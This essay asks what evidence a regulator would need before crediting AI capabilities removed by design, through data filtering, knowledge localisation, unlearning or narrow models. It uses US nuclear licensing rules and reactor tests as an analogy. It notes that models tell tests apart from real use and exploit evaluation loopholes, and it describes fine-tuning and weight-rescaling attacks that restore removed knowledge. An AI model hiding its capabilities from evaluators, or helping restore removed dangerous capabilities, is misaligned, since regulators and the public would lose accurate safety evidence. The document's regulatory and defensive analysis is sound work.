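# What a demonstration standard for crediting designed AI inability would require

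## What it means to credit a capability kept out by design

Some AI developers try to keep a dangerous capability out of a model while building it, rather than testing for the capability afterwards. Suppose a developer filters a language model's training text to remove papers on how dangerous viruses spread and how laboratories alter them. It then tells a regulator that the model knows no dangerous virology, and asks to be excused from other safeguards, such as software that screens conversations for questions about weapons. A regulator that gives the developer *credit* for the removal counts it as protection in the argument that the system is safe, and may let the developer relax other measures in return.

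The developer in this example has real counterparts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, and for some of them they first removed documents about biology with possible uses in weapons from the training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most of the companies training the most capable models already do some basic filtering for safety. The evidence the regulator should ask for before relying on the removal is much less settled.

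### Training, capabilities and safety cases

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program runs through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller body of chosen material. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and an attacker can use it to restore something the developer removed.

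How easily an attacker can do so depends on who holds the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can monitor what users type, block some answers and decide who may fine-tune the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot control later modifications or recall the copies.

The working definition of a capability in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the ability to perform a particular type of task, which is broader than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on factual questions related to biological weapons, but note that real misuse may also require other abilities, such as operating tools or interpreting images. Filtering out virology texts therefore removes, at best, knowledge that a dangerous capability depends on. Virology is also probably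 a favourable case for filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but works poorly for general tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as producing abusive text.

A developer would ask for credit in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A safety case sets out the system's objectives, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The scope includes a margin for improvements after release from better prompting and further training, and the developer must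 write a new case once improvements exceed that margin. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Critics reply that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review, so a poor one can give false assurance.

### Designed inability, found inability and refusal

A safety case can argue that a system is safe because it is unable to do the harmful thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) introduced inability as a category of AI safety case in March 2024, in *Safety Cases*. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, and explained them with a robber and a diamond. Under inability, the robber is an infant who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe even when nobody guards it. Under control, the robber is capable but locked in jail. Under trustworthiness, this particular person is committed to obeying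 the law. Under deference, someone hires a security firm and takes its manager's word that the diamond is safe. In the AI version, that adviser would itself be an AI system.

Clymer and colleagues envisioned a record of failed tests as the evidence for inability. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It then devises harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans. The developer fine-tunes the model to perform the tasks, and the model still fails. An inability whose only evidence is such failures is a *found inability*. A *designed inability* results from a deliberate choice in how the developer built the model.

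Clymer and colleagues discussed removing knowledge by filtering or unlearning, but put it in an appendix, among the control arguments. They thought it too weak to stand alone because many ways of getting around safeguards, such as persuading a person to help, need no special facts. Yet they expected it to remain useful for longer than testing. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list, so an argument that relies on the system failing tests for those capabilities stops working as models improve. A system that lacks a necessary fact might stay harmless in that one respect however capable it becomes, provided that it cannot look the fact up or work it out.

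Since then, it has become harder to establish through testing that a model lacks a capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which means testers could miss a dangerous capability. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. For those models, the companies could no longer argue simply that the models were unable to give such help.

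Engineers from older safety-critical industries would object to relying on failed tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI safety cases call a system safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at the end. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. Safety engineers also prefer to remove a hazard if possible, and reduce the risk only where removal fails. On that view, filtering the pretraining data deserves more attention than a screen added later. But Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can completely design out knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it comes from pretraining data that they consider too vast. A deliberate design choice therefore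 gives a reason to expect that the model will fail the tests, but the developer still has to run them.

Refusal differs from either kind of inability because a model that refuses can do what the user asks but has learned to decline. According to Roland and colleagues, refusal training and output filters restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability intact. An ordinary user may see no difference, since the question goes unanswered either way. The difference appears when someone disguises the request or fine-tunes the model, so a regulator cannot infer designed inability from a transcript of refusals.

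### Four ways to design a capability out

Data filtering is the method in the opening example. O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for listed keywords. In their strict version, they dropped every document with two or more matches, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, used for the last part of training, they ran the flagged documents through a classifier, a small model that labels texts as hazardous or harmless, and put back those it labelled harmless. Filtering of this kind takes less than 1% of the computation used for training. Its weak point is the labelling. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous texts, its precision is only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A looser setting keeps more useful biology but lets more dangerous text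 through, and larger models may need only a little of that text to learn from it. Dangerous passages also turn up inside otherwise harmless documents, which is one argument for filtering token by token.

Developers who use knowledge localisation accept that some dangerous text will enter training and try to control where its effects end up. In the version that Shilov and colleagues tested, the developer reserves a small part of the weights for the dangerous subject. Text labelled as dangerous can change only the reserved weights. For text labelled as safe, the training program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with no clear label trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In experiments on small models, dangerous text that the labelling had missed still changed mainly the reserved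 weights, so the method tolerated labelling errors better than filtering did. In a test on Wikipedia articles, with biology as the subject to remove, the method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. A single training run can serve both a vetted virologist, who gets the virology module, and everyone else, who doesn't. This complicates the claim to credit because the capability still exists on the developer's servers, and "the model cannot do it" is true only of the copies that lack the module.

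Unlearning starts from a finished model and tries to make it lose knowledge that it has already acquired. Researchers use the word loosely, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for a strict sense. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part that the model should forget. Unlearning succeeds if the result is close to what the developer would have got by training from scratch on *D* without *F*. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between two distributions of possible models:

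Dist(unlearned model, model retrained without *F*) ≤ τ

Here Dist is a chosen measure of distance, over the weights or over behaviour, and τ is the tolerance. Many methods called unlearning aim at something else. Some make particular outputs less likely or scramble the model's internal processing of a topic, while others overwrite facts or train the model to refuse. A benchmark that records only whether the model gives the right answer cannot distinguish these from real removal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) also treats the term as overloaded. A regulator who reads that a model has "unlearned" virology therefore needs to ask which of these things the developer did. Caution is also warranted because, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model, the product of pretraining, has it.

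The fourth option is to build a narrow model, trained for one task, with no reason to acquire the dangerous capability. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to the way they are built, with bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. It recommends them wherever they can do the job, but acknowledges that often they cannot. Part of the difficulty is technical. In the experiments of *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of material to learn a narrow skill, because the skill built on others. Skills in large models also tended not to be confined to separate parts that a developer could extract. A narrow model may also specialize in the dangerous field itself. A protein model does little besides biology, so *The Effectiveness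 and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines such models trained without viral proteins, combining a narrow purpose with a filter.

### Credit as a regulatory decision

Nuclear regulators have long distinguished between whether a plant has a safety feature and whether its safety analysis may count on that feature. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 63* describes how applicants who analysed disturbances in a reactor had to assume that certain equipment would fail, and could "only take credit" for other equipment. In 1981 the Commission's reviewers raised concerns about credit for equipment that did not have a safety classification. The equipment was in the plant and might well have worked, but the dispute was over whether the analysis could rely on it.

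The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created alternative emergency-planning rules for new kinds of reactor. One stated aim was to "credit safety enhancements" in newer designs, including passive systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity more than on pumps and operators. Another was to credit the smaller and slower releases of radioactive material that the Commission expected from small reactors in an accident. An operator that uses these rules can have an emergency planning zone scaled to the hazard of its plant. The credit is partial, because the operator must still show in drills and exercises that it can respond to an accident.

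In 1993 the Commission judged that it was too early to reach a conclusion on emergency planning for advanced reactors. It kept the existing requirements in force and told its staff to propose technical criteria and methods for justifying simpler requirements. Although the Commission was already open to safer designs, it did not adopt a general rule that changed the requirements to account for them until thirty years later. It also expects new safety features to be tested before it relies on them.

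An AI regulator could likewise recommend or even require data filtering and still grant no credit for it. O'Brien and colleagues take a similar view, calling filtering a promising layer of defence and arguing for combining it with others. A regulator that does grant credit also has to specify which safeguard the developer may relax. Filtering out virology texts has no bearing on protection against cyberattacks. Even within virology, it is a poor reason to drop controls on search tools, because a filtered model can still use a passage it is given.

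Releasing a model's weights is the extreme case, because the developer gives up monitoring, screening and the power to withdraw the model. If it justifies the release by arguing that the model never contained the dangerous knowledge, it is asking for that absence to be accepted in place of nearly every other safeguard it could have applied.

### The cost of a wrong decision

A regulator who grants credit wrongly allows another safeguard to be removed while the danger remains. The filter may have missed some texts, or an attacker may restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, and the screen that might have caught the misuse is no longer running. The public could then be worse off than with an unfiltered model and a full set of ordinary safeguards. A persuasive document makes this mistake easier to make. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what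 their authors already wanted to approve.

Wrongly refusing credit causes harm more slowly. A developer that filters carefully loses some useful training data, and its model may become less helpful to people who develop vaccines. If it then faces the same obligations as a competitor that only trained its model to refuse, it has little commercial reason to filter carefully again. This argument is limited because companies already do basic filtering without any promise of credit. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that the developers who mentioned such filtering did not say precisely what they removed, by what method, how much, or how they checked the result. Offering credit in exchange for those details would give developers a reason to provide them.

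The two mistakes also differ in how easily a regulator can correct them. A regulator can reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives, although the reversal won't add the filter to a model already trained without it. It can also withdraw credit from a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking safety cases and revoke certification when new evidence undermines them. Nobody can revoke the release of an open-weight model, so a request to credit one needs the strongest evidence before the decision.

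## How nuclear regulators test safety features before relying on them

A company that wants to run a new kind of nuclear reactor in the United States must first show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor's safety features work. Nearly all American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. In an accident, most of them depend on pumps to supply that water. Some newer designs have passive systems that instead hold water in tanks above the reactor and use gravity to deliver it. Gravity needs no electricity, but its force is weak enough that a sticking valve or a small pressure difference can hold the water back.

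The designer of such a plant asks for credit, much like the AI developer that filters its training data. This is only an analogy because the nuclear rules do not mention AI, but they state in a few sentences what evidence the regulator needs before it relies on an unfamiliar feature.

### The rule, clause by clause

The main rule is 10 CFR 50.43(e), in *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. It covers designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors the NRC licensed before 1997, and designs that rely on "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" for safety. An applicant can satisfy it by meeting three conditions or by testing a prototype plant.

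Under the three-condition route, the applicant must demonstrate the performance of each safety feature through analysis, appropriate test programmes, experience or a combination of these. For a tank that drains by gravity, the applicant must show that water leaves the tank as claimed. A valve with a long record in existing plants may not need a new test.

The applicant must also show, using any of the same kinds of evidence, that the safety features' effects on one another are acceptable. Features that work well alone can interfere with each other. For example, gas escaping from one tank can slow the drop in pressure that another tank needs before it can drain.

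The remaining condition is that enough data exist on the features to assess the "analytical tools used for safety analyses", which are mainly computer programs that predict how the plant will behave. The data must cover a sufficient range of normal operation, transients (temporary disturbances, such as the loss of a pump) and specified accidents. The rule does not offer analysis as a way to meet this condition. The data are used to check the analysis, so they must come from measurements.

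The prototype route replaces all three conditions with "acceptable testing of a prototype plant" over the same range of operation, transients and accidents. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the prototype's location, safety features and operation to protect the public and the staff during the tests. Both routes deal with accidents, while deliberate attacks fall under separate security rules built around what the NRC calls a design basis threat.

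The rule therefore does not require every kind of test, and an applicant can in principle satisfy much of it with calculation and past experience. In policy statements of 1986 and 1989, the NRC expected that advanced designs not cooled by water would probably need prototype testing. When it revised its licensing rules in 2007, it explained that it still favoured prototypes but would not require them, according to *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (NRC, 2017).

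An applicant that does not use a prototype must finish all the tests it relies on before the NRC issues a licence. If the NRC finds the data insufficient, it can require the first plant to be a prototype.

### The newer wording in Part 53

Applicants can now choose a different set of rules, called Part 53. The commissioners approved it on 26 March 2026 after nearly six years of work, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, and it took effect on 29 April.

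Section 53.440(a)(1) of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Design requirements*, is the counterpart to section 50.43(e). It requires an applicant to demonstrate that each required design feature meets defined "functional design criteria", using analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination of these. The demonstration must account for interdependent effects throughout the plant and the range of conditions under which the features have to work over the plant's lifetime.

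In April 2026 the NRC (2026) described the two texts as closely aligned and as reflecting the same basic requirement, but some differences matter to anyone who wants to borrow the approach. Part 53 treats the prototype as one of several kinds of evidence, whereas 50.43(e) makes it a separate route. Part 53 also ties the demonstration to criteria that the designer must define, which establishes what counts as working before any test is run. However, 50.43(e) is the clearer model on data for checking the analytical tools, because section 53.440(a)(1) has no separate clause about such data.

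The rules changed again in October 2026, when the NRC amended both sections to let applicants cite an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, which run their own reactor projects. The April proposal would have listed such an authorisation, together with successful testing, as a third option inside 50.43(e). The final version puts it in a separate paragraph, 50.43(f), and requires the applicant to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfies the NRC's rules, including 50.43(e), and to address any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions. An earlier test can therefore count as evidence, but the applicant must still explain why it applies to the proposed plant.

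The amendment was due to take effect in late November, based on the timetable in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It stems from President Trump's May 2025 orders, which required the NRC to finish approvals of new designs within 18 months. Critics said the administration was reducing the agency's independence, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026).

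### Separate-effects, integral and prototype tests

The 2017 roadmap defines the kinds of test an applicant can use. A separate-effects test is an experiment on one parameter or process in one part of a system, such as how quickly heat passes into water while steam flows the other way. Engineers use the results to check the equation that describes the process and to find out how large its error might be.

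An integral test (the NRC calls it an "integral effects test") is an experiment on how a large system behaves as a whole. It is meant to show that engineers have identified the interactions between parts and processes and can predict them correctly. Many integral tests use a loop of pipes and tanks with no nuclear fuel.

A prototype test is one that an applicant runs to satisfy the prototype route in 50.43(e). The prototype is a real nuclear plant, similar to the planned commercial plant in size and all features, although it may have extra safety features during the test period. It can also sell electricity, and the NRC expects that any prototype eventually would, because a company would have spent so much on it.

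A prototype rarely replaces smaller experiments. The NRC expects applicants to combine results from the prototype with tests of systems and components elsewhere. For example, engineers can hold fuel in a test reactor at a steady temperature higher than the prototype would ever reach, and so measure the margin before the fuel fails.

### Starting with the least burdensome test

The NRC decides which tests a safety claim needs by using a procedure from a 1991 staff paper, *Prototype Decisions for Advanced Reactor Designs* (SECY-91-074). The procedure starts when the staff find that calculations, existing experiments, operating experience and expert judgement do not justify the claim. They may reach that view because the uncertainties are large, or because the consequences would be severe if the feature failed. In 2017 the NRC reprinted the paper in full and added that designers should go through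 the procedure themselves, long before they apply.

The applicant takes one claim at a time, states what a test would have to establish, and then works through a series of questions that starts with simple tests and moves to elaborate ones.

| What is in doubt? | Test that can settle it |
|---|---|
| The performance or reliability of a component, such as a valve | Component test or separate-effects test |
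| What operators will do, or how they will work with automation | Simulator or full-size mock-up |
| The performance of a complete system, such as emergency cooling | System test, or an integral loop without nuclear fuel |
| The nuclear behaviour of the core | Tests in a facility built to measure the physics of the core |
| How systems interact, or whether the whole plant works | Scale test if one is adequate, otherwise a full-scale integrated test or a prototype |

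The applicant may choose the least burdensome test that provides the insight it needs, and should consider a full-scale prototype only "as a last resort". After listing the tests for every claim, it looks for tests it can combine. Combining tests saves money and can also expose interactions nobody had thought to look for between parts that engineers would otherwise test separately.

The 1991 paper also notes that older plants achieve reliability by having several components, often of different types, that can do the same job. When designers of simpler plants remove some of these, each remaining component has to be more reliable than before. Its record in older plants may then no longer be good enough, even though the component has not changed. By analogy, evidence that justified data filtering as one of several layers would not automatically justify it after the developer removed the others.

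If the results do not support the claim, the procedure requires the applicant to redesign the plant or revise the test, which it may do if it finds a weakness in the test's method or stated objective. Allowing revisions is reasonable because experiments do go wrong, but it also gives applicants a way to explain away unwelcome results. The NRC makes the final decision on whether the results are acceptable, and its staff may review the test plan and watch the tests.

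### What integral tests catch

A dispute in the early 1990s shows why tests of single parts are not always enough. Westinghouse had designed the AP600, a light-water reactor whose emergency cooling used no pumps. It planned separate-effects tests of the valves and tanks, plus a small integral test at low pressure at Oregon State University, and argued that these and its computer analysis would be enough. The NRC's staff disagreed, and Taylor (1992), in *Integral System Testing Requirements for Westinghouse's AP600 Plant*, asked the commissioners to require a large integral test at full height and full pressure unless Westinghouse changed the design.

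The staff were concerned about how the parts depended on each other. When a pipe breaks, a set of tanks starts to drain into the reactor while the pressure is still high. A large storage tank holds much more water, but it can drain only after the pressure has fallen close to that of the surrounding building. Valves therefore open in stages to lower the pressure, and each stage opens when the water in the first set of tanks has dropped to a particular level. If something stops those tanks from draining, the valves open late, the pressure stays high, and the storage tank cannot drain when the core needs its water.

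A separate-effects test would probably miss how a plant's systems affect one another. The experimenters can measure how a tank drains, but they have to choose the pressure and temperature at its outlet. In an accident, these change from moment to moment as the other parts respond. Taylor wrote that separate-effects tests could not simulate such changing conditions or account for interactions between systems. They also could not account for interactions with equipment that had no safety classification. Operators would probably start the ordinary pumps early in an accident, and nobody had tested how those pumps would affect the gravity-driven systems.

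The staff already had some evidence of trouble from preliminary computer simulations. In some, water circulated between a pipe and the tanks, which stopped the flow into the reactor. In others, gas slowed the fall in pressure, or the storage tank drained only in bursts. Any of these problems could leave the fuel uncovered. But nobody had fully checked the computer models against experiments, so the simulations could not settle whether the danger was real, and Taylor warned the commissioners to treat the results with extreme caution.

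Taylor allowed Westinghouse to run the large test, produce validated analyses that settled the matter, or change the design so that it depended less on the uncertain systems, for instance by adding a reliable way to inject water at high pressure. Westinghouse later ran full-height, full-pressure tests, and the NRC certified the AP600 in 1999.

Taylor also had a precedent for the danger of testing late. Engineers fully understood how Babcock & Wilcox reactors behaved as a system only after tests in MIST, a full-height, full-pressure facility. Those tests took place after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which happened in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

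The best-known surprise from an integral test came from Semiscale, a small loop in Idaho with an electrically heated core. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers used it to study what happens when a main cooling pipe breaks. They injected emergency water as the system lost pressure, but most of it never reached the core because escaping steam swept it around the core and out through the break. The injection equipment would have passed a test on its own, since the water entered the loop as intended.

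Critics of the industry took the result as evidence that emergency cooling might fail in real reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, replied that Semiscale was too small and too simple to represent a power plant. Both had a point, because a small loop can reveal a mechanism without showing how strong it is at full size. The regulators eventually adopted a cautious assumption. Under Appendix K to Part 50, a standard analysis of a break in a cold inlet pipe must treat all the emergency water injected during this early period as lost, so it gets no credit for that water even though the equipment stays in the plant.

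### Scale

The argument over Semiscale was about scaling, or how to relate a small experiment to a large plant. A model half as tall as the plant behaves differently from it in some ways. In a system that runs on gravity, the height difference between the tank and the reactor drives the flow, so a shorter model has a weaker driving force. Surface tension also affects the flow in a model's very narrow pipes, but would not matter in the real plant.

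According to preliminary plans that Taylor described, the Oregon loop would be a quarter of the AP600's height and about 1/226 of its volume. It could operate at up to 250 or 300 pounds per square inch. One of the plant's emergency systems starts to inject water at 700 pounds per square inch, so the loop could not reproduce the conditions in which that system starts.

Engineers can correct for some of these differences through calculation, but Taylor considered certain distortions unavoidable in any smaller facility. The 1991 staff paper likewise warned that a scale test is only as reliable as its scaling factors, and that some phenomena appear only at full size. An applicant may build a smaller reactor instead of a full prototype, and the NRC will use whatever data from it applies. The applicant must then show that the results hold for the larger plant.

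### Testing a whole plant

In a test loop with electric heaters, the experimenters control the heat. In a real reactor, the heat comes from a chain reaction, which speeds up or slows down as the temperature changes. An electrically heated loop therefore cannot test some designers' claim that their reactor will reduce its own power if it overheats.

In April 1986, engineers tested whether a reactor that lost its cooling would power down without its automatic shutdown system or any action by the operators. They used the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small government reactor in Idaho cooled by liquid sodium. They ran it at its full power of about 62 megawatts of heat, kept the automatic shutdown system from responding, and switched off the main cooling pumps. As the core warmed up, it expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down. Later that day they repeated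 the test, this time cutting off the system that carried heat away from the reactor. The power fell again, and the fuel was undamaged.

Chinese engineers did a comparable test in 2023 at the HTR-PM, a helium-cooled, commercial-scale demonstration plant in Shandong province. The plant has two reactors, each designed for 250 megawatts of heat. In August and September, the engineers ran each reactor in turn at 200 megawatts and then cut off its powered cooling. Both cooled down naturally, without an emergency cooling system. These tests are much stronger demonstrations than a loop could provide, because the core, surrounding structures and cooling systems all responded together. But they covered only a few events on particular days, and the HTR-PM reactors were at four-fifths of their design power.

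A plant's age also affects what such a test can establish. Operators of today's light-water reactors replace about a third of the fuel at each refuelling, and the NRC estimates that it takes four or five refuellings for the mixture of new and used fuel to settle into a steady pattern, called the equilibrium core. 50.43(e) requires evidence that covers this equilibrium core. A new core contains less of the long-lived radioactive material that would matter most in a release. Some safety functions may also work better at the start than later, and others worse. For one gas-cooled design, the Department of Energy proposed a prototype period of at least five years.

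During that period the public lives near a plant whose safety is partly unproven. The NRC can require a remote site, extra safety systems, additional emergency planning, a start-up in stages, limits on operating conditions or a shorter licence, but only where the design needs further verification. The applicant estimates how uncertain its safety analysis is before the tests, predicts how much the tests will reduce that uncertainty, and proposes measures to cover the difference. It should also assume higher failure rates at first, because new plants tend to break down more often. For each restriction, the applicant proposes what results would justify removing it.

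Extra safety systems could invalidate the test if they performed the function that the new design was supposed to perform. The 1991 paper therefore treats any use of the backup equipment as a sign that the design, its assumptions or its reliability has failed, so the safety claim does not pass even though the public stays protected. An AI regulator could extend this nuclear practice by keeping the ordinary safeguards running while it evaluates a filtered model, and counting every case where they were needed against the claim that the model lacks the capability.

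Some tests might destroy the plant even with these precautions. The 1991 paper allows applicants to run them at partial power or replace them with tests of individual components and features.

The NRC noted in 2017 that the American industry had discussed prototypes for many years but had never used one to test the safety features of an advanced design. TerraPower has since moved closer to operating a new type of plant. On 4 March 2026 the NRC approved a construction permit for the company's sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Wyoming. This was the first approval of a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water in more than 40 years, according to *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (Nuclear News, 2026). The NRC's reviewers found the preliminary design sufficient for a permit but noted some remaining uncertainties, according to Utility Dive.

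The construction permit allows TerraPower to build the plant but does not settle how the company will satisfy the testing requirements in 50.43(e). Those requirements apply to operating licences and several other approvals, but not to construction permits, so TerraPower must still meet them before it can operate the plant.

### From tests to a predictive model

Even a large test programme covers only a small share of what could happen to a plant, because a pipe can break in many places, by different amounts, while different equipment is out of service. The NRC therefore relies on computer programs to predict how most accidents would unfold, and uses tests to check whether it can trust the predictions.

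Separate-effects tests provide the program's equations for individual processes and the likely error in each. Engineers then use the program to predict the results of an integral test and compare the prediction with the measurements. A mismatch may mean that an equation is wrong or that the program omits an interaction. Data from a whole plant can reduce the remaining uncertainty because they do not have to be scaled up from a smaller model. The NRC notes that an applicant could use the lower uncertainty to justify higher power, higher temperatures or longer periods between refuellings. Researchers in several countries later compared their own programs' predictions with the temperatures recorded in the 1986 EBR-II tests.

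A program needs more data when its assumptions are less cautious. Older licensing calculations included deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which left room for errors in the model. For the AP600, Westinghouse intended to use "best-estimate" models, which are designed to make the most realistic prediction. Taylor pointed out that this removed much of the safety margin, so the models had to be checked against data from the plant's entire operating range. An applicant with less data could compensate by assuming the worst, as Appendix K requires for the emergency water.

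This use of models is the hardest part of the nuclear approach to transfer to AI. A regulator could copy the sequence of tests fairly directly, but passed tests are little evidence about an untested case without a reliable way to infer what would happen in it. In reactor licensing, regulators make that inference with a computer program that has already predicted experiments correctly. The NRC can accept the program's prediction for a pipe break that nobody has staged, provided that the pressures, temperatures and flows lie within the range the experiments covered.

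## The claim to be demonstrated and its premises

Claims about what an AI model cannot do are often much looser than predictions about a reactor, which engineers can check against measurements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is not capable of causing serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No developer of an open-weight model could support that claim, because anyone with enough money and data can train the missing capability into the model. A regulator could not test the claim either, because it sets no limit on the attacks to try.

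A developer that wants credit for a designed inability should make a claim that a test can refute:

*No attacker with a stated form of access and a stated attack budget can bring this system to a stated capability level within a stated period.*

The developer and the regulator have to specify the access, budget, capability level and period before testing begins. The access might be a chat window, a fine-tuning service or a copy of the weights. The budget covers compute, data, skill and time. The capability level is a score on tests that experts have linked to real harm, and the period is how long the claim stands before someone must examine it again.

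The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for later improvements, which covers a year of better prompting and supporting software, and further training with over 10% of the compute used in pretraining. For the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, 10% would be about 55 billion tokens. Their longest fine-tuning attack used 305 million, roughly 180 times fewer. A model could withstand that attack with most of the sample case's margin still untested.

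### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal version of the claim for attackers who fine-tune a released model. Let θ be the released weights and θₜ the weights after *t* steps of the attack. An attack *A* specifies which weights to train, by what algorithm, with what step size and on which examples in what order. The loss *L* measures the model's average error on the attacker's material, so a lower loss means the model has become better at the attacker's task. The recovery time is the first step at which the expected loss falls to a threshold ε:

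τ(θ; *A*) = the smallest *t* for which E[*L*(θₜ)] ≤ ε

E stands for the average over any chance events in the attack. If the loss never falls that far, the recovery time is infinite. A defender has to worry about the best attack available, so the robust recovery time is the least of these over the whole family of allowed attacks:

τ\*(θ) = the smallest τ(θ; *A*) over all allowed attacks *A*

Suppose the family contains three attacks. One reaches the threshold after 900 steps, another after 400, and the third never does. The robust recovery time is 400 steps, the shortest of the three.

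A regulator would need to adapt this definition by setting the threshold as a score on capability tests instead of a loss. Loss is convenient to use during training, but a model can predict virology texts well without being able to help anyone in a laboratory.

Steps are also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A count of steps also leaves out preparation. Rosati and colleagues removed some knowledge of news topics from a small language model, then rescaled certain weights without changing its outputs. In a single comparison, the rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover the knowledge from 280 to 25.

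The regulator should therefore ask for a recovery cost that includes preparation, data and skilled labour. Finding a good attack also costs money, but if the method becomes public, only the first attacker has to pay for it.

### The six premises

The best-developed model for such an argument is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which covers cyberattack capabilities and was a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. The template starts from the broad claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support.

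The developer starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. An example is a person without security expertise who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks, such as challenges in which the AI must find a string of text hidden in a computer system, runs the AI on them, and compares its scores with those of people at known skill levels.

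Each step depends on an assumption that the developer must state and defend, such as that the proxy tasks predict real-world performance. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. One is that a developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model does badly.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template's argument starts from a finished model, so it has no place for evidence about how the developer built the model. Clymer and colleagues also covered later modification of the model, but their argument too rested on the model failing capability tests. An argument for crediting a designed inability can combine these elements and add a premise about the design itself.

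| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The removal step worked | Records of what the developer removed, the filter's error rates on texts that experts labelled, and a comparison with a twin model |
| 2. The released model therefore lacks the capability | Proxy tasks, with a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance |
| 3. The system as used, with tools and other models, lacks it too | The same tasks with search, supplied documents and other models available |
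| 4. Restoring the capability costs more than a stated sum | Attacks by skilled teams that record everything they spend |
| 5. Relevant attackers cannot or would not pay that sum | Assessments of who the attackers are, what they can afford and what their alternatives cost |
| 6. All this holds for later versions | New tests after specified changes, and an expiry date |

The "therefore" in the second premise does not follow automatically, because a filter can remove every text on its list and still leave the model able to work out the answers from related science. The developer has to test for this, and the tests can mislead, because a model that is only good at multiple-choice tests can seem to know virology. On one set of four-choice questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. As precautions, they dropped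 the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

The premise about the system as used can become false even if nobody changes the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that a model might use other models released later as tools. The claim must therefore cover a period short enough for the regulator to foresee roughly which tools will be available.

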